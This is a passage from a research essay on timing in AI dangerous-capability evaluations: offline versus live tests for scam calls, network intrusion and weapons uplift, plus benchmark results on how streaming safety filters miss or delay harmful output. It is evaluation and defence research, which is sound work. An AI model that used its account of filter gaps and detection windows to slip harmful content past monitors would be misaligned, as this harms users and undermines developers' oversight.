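This makes it hard to tell from the results whether an agent would succeed or fail against a well-defended company. A success on the range does not show that the agent could avoid detection, and a slow success counts the same as a fast one. If evaluators recorded the time of each step and each alarm, readers could at least estimate when a security team could have stepped in.

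Human defenders would make such a test more realistic but harder to repeat. A team might be alert in the morning and tired in the afternoon, and it would learn the attacker's usual methods after a few runs. Software that cancels a password a fixed time after an alarm would be less realistic, but it would respond to every model in the same way.

### European rules and reporting standards

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter sets two requirements for elicitation that are relevant to timing. Developers should put at least as much effort into eliciting a model's capabilities as realistic misusers would, and they should set up the model the way they expect people to use it, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding.

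For a real-time voice model, these requirements can lead to different tests. A fraudster who calls strangers needs responses at the pace of conversation, as does the expected customer, which suggests a live test. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the strongest text model available and wait, which suggests an offline test with a generous budget. The code does not settle which test to use for a given risk, so a developer first has to work out how the harm would happen.

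Better reporting would let outsiders check that choice. *STREAM* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for what developers should disclose about their evaluations, including how they elicited the model's abilities. Its first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. These mostly consist of questions and planning tasks for which a reply is just as useful a minute later, so the standard is a poor template for reporting evaluations that involve a live phone call or an attack on a defended network. Those reports would also need to state the reply times, what happened while the model was computing, and whether the person on the call or the network's defender could react.

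## Should dangerous-capability tests run in real time?

Most capability tests should stay offline. Real-time tests are worth adding for threats in which a victim or an opponent reacts to the model, and tests of safeguards should run at the speed of the product they protect. Few researchers discuss both real-time performance and dangerous capabilities, and hardly any have argued this question directly. Arguments in this section without a named source are inferences from combining the two bodies of research.

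### Arguments for staying offline

The main argument for testing without a real-time limit is that offline performance sets an upper bound on live performance. If a model fails a dangerous task with the clock paused and all the help it could use, it will also fail the live version. If it succeeds, the developer may overestimate the live danger, but that is safer than underestimating it.

It is hard to ensure that a model gets "all the help it could use". Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests for misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators can gain an edge from access that attackers lack, for example to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart don't discuss timing, but their condition is harder to meet in a live test, because evaluators can also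 choose the wrong reasoning effort, use slow servers or forget to let the model write scripts. A model's failure in a live test is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a failure offline.

Offline tests are also easier to repeat, although their scores still depend on the computers that run them. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses a method from the same post, which involves running the tasks with ample time and hardware and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and less noise. A live test can't use this method because it is meant to measure how the time limit affects scores. A simulated clock such as the Token Clock removes the noise from servers but has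 other problems.

Many severe harms have no deadline. Someone who wants help designing a weapon can leave a model running overnight, and a live clock would lower the model's score for a reason that doesn't matter to that person. This argument against real-time testing has no good rebuttal for such threats, but it doesn't apply to threats that have a deadline.

Finally, a low live score may not last, because training, scripts and faster servers can recover much of the lost performance. In *Beyond Scaling*, the reasoning model GLM-4.6 did well in real-time battles because it ran on highly optimised infrastructure. In the earlier invented example, if the right action changes every two seconds on average, halving the slow model's response time raises its live score from 20% to 43% without any change to its weights. A developer should therefore not drop safeguards because of a low live score alone.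 This limits how a developer should use the score, but it isn't a reason to avoid measuring it.

### Arguments for a live clock

Some harms, such as scam calls, happen only in live interaction, and a model's score on a written test doesn't set an upper limit on how well it could carry them out. The automated caller in the secretary experiment had to hold a spoken conversation, and only a live test could have measured how well it did. The best-documented frauds didn't need an AI that could do this, so the point should not be exaggerated.

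Offline scores can also rank models in the wrong order. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 14- and 32-billion versions under tight time limits but fell behind them as the limits relaxed. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a tiny model built for the shooting game made ten kills even in a slowed-down mode, while the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron, which took 27 seconds per decision, made none. Speed explains only part of that difference, because the tiny model is a specialist and played more games. Kang and colleagues call for latency-aware evaluation because of such trade-offs, though their focus is trading and games.

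For dangerous capabilities, the wrong order does less damage than it seems to. Suppose a developer has a slow, strong model and a fast, weaker one. If the offline tests are good and the slow model is also the better one offline at the dangerous task, then

fast model, live ≤ fast model, offline ≤ slow model, offline

If the slow model stays below the threshold offline, the fast model stays below it live, even if the fast model beats the slow one in live tests. A developer can therefore clear the fast model by testing the slow one offline. Once the slow model has crossed the threshold, its score no longer shows that the fast model is below it, and the developer has to test the fast model itself.

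The remaining argument for real-time tests is that offline tests cause false alarms, but these alarms are false only about live misuse. If a model can complete a dangerous task only when its environment pauses while it computes, safeguards against live misuse inconvenience legitimate users for little benefit. But a model that can break into a network when given an hour per step may fail against alert defenders and still endanger every organisation whose network nobody watches. Safeguards are wasted only if the ability is useless without speed, as with a voice agent that persuades people but takes a minute to reply.

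### Three kinds of deadline

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, list cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons and advanced persuasion as examples of large-scale harms. They don't sort them by timing, but these harms have very different deadlines:

| Who or what sets the deadline | Examples | Suitable capability test |
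|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Weapons design, most vulnerability research | Offline, with a large budget |
| An opponent | Intrusion into a defended network | Offline first, then against defenders who react |
| The other person in a conversation | Impersonation, manipulation by voice | Live |

Vulnerability research has no deadline as long as attackers work on their own copy of a program. This changes when the program's maker publishes a fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then have to exploit it before everyone installs the fix. They may have days, so a model's ten-second pauses still don't matter, but the total time it needs might.

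Total time also matters more than reply time in an intrusion. An evaluator could run the same attack with no defenders, then with defenders who cut off the intruder eight hours, one hour or ten minutes after the first alarm. An agent that needs three hours after the first alarm to steal the data succeeds in the first two cases and fails in the other two. This result is more useful than a single score because an organisation can compare it with how quickly its own security team responds.

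In a conversation, the model has about a second for each reply. If it takes longer, the other person may become suspicious or hang up.

Steps in the same crime can have different time limits. In a romance scam, the scammer can reply slowly to text messages but has to respond live on a video call. Evaluators should therefore sort the individual steps of an attack by how quickly they require a response, rather than sorting whole categories such as "fraud" or "cyber". For a romance scam, they could test text messages with generous reply times and test the video call separately, which would show which step a model can take over.

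### Testing safeguards at the speed of the product

Capability tests measure what a model could do without safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how much of that capability a misuser can still use when safeguards are in place. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both. The score without safeguards shows what could happen if someone stole the model or bypassed its refusals, and the score with them shows whether the company can offer the model through a chat service.

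As an illustration, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) sets arbitrary thresholds of 60% accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% for accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who looked only at capability would have treated the two models alike.

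Tests with and without safeguards can need different timing. A thief can run a stolen model on any hardware for as long as necessary, so the developer's slow servers offer no protection, and the test without safeguards should allow plenty of time. A filter, however, has to work at the product's actual speed. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that a streaming product with an ordinary filter can either hold back the whole answer until the filter has finished, which makes users wait, or show the text immediately and risk exposing them to harmful content before the filter reacts.

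A filter that checks an answer as it appears has less text to judge than one that checks the finished answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the filter stops the answer there, it may block a chemistry lesson, but if it waits, the user may see the procedure.

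*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures the cost of deciding early. Alibaba's Qwen team built one filter that reads complete answers and another that checks every token as it arrives. Researchers usually score filters by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

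These are the average scores, where 100 is perfect:

| Filter size (parameters) | English, complete answers | English, streaming | Multilingual, complete answers | Multilingual, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

The streaming filters score on average 1.8 to 3.6 points lower than the non-streaming ones. They also have a different output layer and different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of streaming. The Qwen team attributes the loss to partial context and strict latency limits. The loss is larger on some tests. On XSTest, which consists mostly of harmless answers to questions that sound dangerous, the non-streaming 8-billion-parameter filter scored 93.7 and the streaming one scored 88.9.

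Much more can go wrong if a developer simply applies a filter for finished answers to partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, did this with three sizes of classifier and then trained new versions for partial text. The score is the average of the F1 for harmless and for harmful answers:

| Classifier size (parameters) | Complete answers | Same classifier, partial answers | Trained for partial answers |
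|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The middle columns show the effect of running in real time, since the classifier stays the same and only the amount of text it can see changes. The 7-billion-parameter classifier caught slightly more of the harmful answers when it read partial text, but it also stopped 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7%. One likely reason is that a filter that checks an answer after every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Training for partial text removed almost all of the loss in performance. With that training, the largest classifier scored higher than it had on complete answers, though its score on complete answers was unusually low, below those of the two smaller models.

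HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming filter with only 0.8 billion parameters, averaged 83.6 on six English tests, level with the best Qwen3Guard filters that check complete answers. Lenin and colleagues used errors on those tests to plan part of its training and also tuned its decision rule on them, so it may do worse on new material. An early version was tried on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question and got only 13.9% of the pairs right, because it had learned to classify the question instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues corrected this fault, which a test without such pairs could miss.

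### What the user receives before the filter reacts

F1 doesn't measure how much of a harmful answer reaches the user before the filter stops it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that a monitor can identify a forbidden passage and still fail if it has already released the piece of text that completed the passage. Evaluators should therefore score the text that reached the user.

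Kavumba and colleagues tested filters on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the sentence where the harm begins. Their own filter, which estimates how an answer is likely to continue, stopped 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's streaming filter stopped 89.9% by that point and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%.

A filter can count as "on time" even though the user may already have read the whole harmful sentence. In speech, a 20-word sentence lasts about eight seconds, and the product can't take it back. A filter that stops every answer at the first word would also score well, so the measure needs a second test on harmless answers. Kavumba and colleagues ran one, and the two filters had similarly low false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.6%.

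*SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence before the user sees it, which gives the filter some look-ahead without delaying the entire answer. In a voice assistant, even this may add a noticeable silence. Only a live test would show whether callers tolerate the pause, or whether a developer would turn off the check to remove it.

### A paired protocol

For threats with a deadline, evaluators could run the same tasks under four conditions:

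1. Offline ceiling: pause the clock, give the model its best tools and a large budget, and allow several attempts.
2. Slowed clock: run the tasks at several reduced speeds, for example 64, 16 and 4 times slower than normal.
3. Live, default settings: run them at normal speed with the settings an ordinary customer gets.
4. Live, adapted: let a team prepare the model for live use with scripts, written rules, a faster partner model or training, and record how much time and money this took.

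The model version and hardware should stay the same throughout, except where the preparation changes the model, and the results should state both.

Aggarwal and Welleck have done most of this for harmless games. Letting GPT-6 Astra write code was a simple form of adaptation.

The slowed runs confirm that timing is the cause, and they also help predict how a model would score on faster servers. Slowing a task to a quarter of its normal speed gives a model about the same chance of success as keeping the task at normal speed and having the model answer four times as fast. Astra's 17% at quarter speed is therefore a rough forecast of its real-time score on servers that made it four times as fast.

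Evaluators should also run the adapted model with the clock paused, to separate gains in skill from gains in speed. If the adapted model's live score exceeds the offline score that was supposed to be the ceiling, they need to repeat the offline test with better elicitation.

The protocol needs changes for threats that involve people, because evaluators can't slow down a listener. They could use the randomised trial suggested earlier for the secretary experiment, replacing the offline test with typed chat and the slowed clock with added delays. For intrusions, they could vary how quickly the defenders react.

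### One model, three scores

Suppose a model scores 70% offline, 15% live with default settings and 45% live after adaptation. The developer has committed to add safeguards at 40%. The decision then depends on the testing rule:

| Testing rule | Score that decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test only | 70% | Add safeguards |
| Live test with default settings only | 15% | Release without added safeguards |
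| Offline test, but a low default live score cancels the alarm | 15% | Release without added safeguards |
| Offline test, but only a low adapted live score cancels the alarm | 45% | Add safeguards |

The rules that rely on default settings give the wrong answer, because a prepared attacker can reach 45% with the same model. The offline rule gives the right answer at the lowest cost. The live tests don't change the decision in this example, but they show that the danger depends on the attacker preparing.

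If the adapted model scored 25%, the offline rule would still require safeguards, while the last rule in the table would allow a release without them. But if this model also scored 42% on tasks slowed by a factor of four, the exemption would be safe only until somebody could make the model about four times as fast. The exemption would also cover only the threat that requires live performance. If the same ability is useful without a deadline, the decision would depend on the 70% offline score.

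Small tests also leave a model's true rate uncertain. A score of 45% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%, so it doesn't show that the model is above 40%. Evaluators would need nearly 400 tasks to tell 45% from 40% with the usual 95% confidence. A cautious developer could instead cancel an alarm only if the whole range is below the threshold. A score of 25% on 100 tasks would meet that requirement, since its range is about 18% to 34%.

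### Costs and failure modes

For agents, the protocol is affordable. Each live attempt with Astra cost Aggarwal and Welleck $4.50. At that price, running 100 tasks once costs $450, and running them three times under each of six conditions (one with the clock paused, three slowed and two live) costs about $8,100. Slowed runs can take a long time, since a five-minute task at one-sixteenth speed lasts up to 80 minutes. Adaptation is likely to be more expensive because it takes skilled people.

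Tests with participants cost far more. A secretary experiment with four conditions would need 2,600 people, based on the 650 per group estimated earlier. Developers could reserve these trials for models that have crossed a threshold in a cheaper typed test, or whose voice abilities are clearly new.

Server and network delays are the most obvious source of error. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), which tests whether models watching a video warn of danger in time, found that the slowest 5% of responses typically took at least two to five times as long as the median response. If a voice service with a median delay of one second followed this pattern, a caller who heard 40 replies would wait at least two to five seconds for about two of them. Those two delays might make the caller suspicious, but they would not be apparent from the average delay.

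Measuring rare delays takes many responses. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed test for AI in cars, measures the time within which 99.9% of responses arrive. Only one response in 1,000 is slower, so a tester needs about 10,000 responses to see ten such delays. The organisers chose 99.9% partly so that a test would take about a day instead of weeks. A test of persuasion doesn't need that precision, but it should report the median delay and the delays for the slowest 5% of replies.

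A perfectly fast connection would also be unrealistic, since real calls drop out. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and similar machines, accuracy and average latency are weak predictors of performance in use. The survey recommends tests that add irregular delays and lost data. Evaluators could record these disturbances once and replay them for every model, so that every model gets the same connection.

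Simulated time avoids most of these problems but can hide how much slow replies would hurt a model's performance, as it does in τ-Voice. Results from a clock that counts tokens apply to actual use only if evaluators state how many tokens per second the model produces. A simulated clock is therefore best for comparing models, and evaluators should check a sample of its results against real-time runs.

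Real-time test results go out of date as hardware improves. By the earlier formula, if a situation changes every two seconds on average, a model with 90% offline accuracy stays below 40% in real time only while it needs more than 1.6 seconds to answer. A developer who relies on such a result could publish the response time at which it no longer holds and repeat the test before the model gets that fast. Attackers can also speed up a model whose weights are public by compressing it or running it on better chips, so the developer should test such a model on the fastest hardware an attacker could plausibly rent, not on its own servers.
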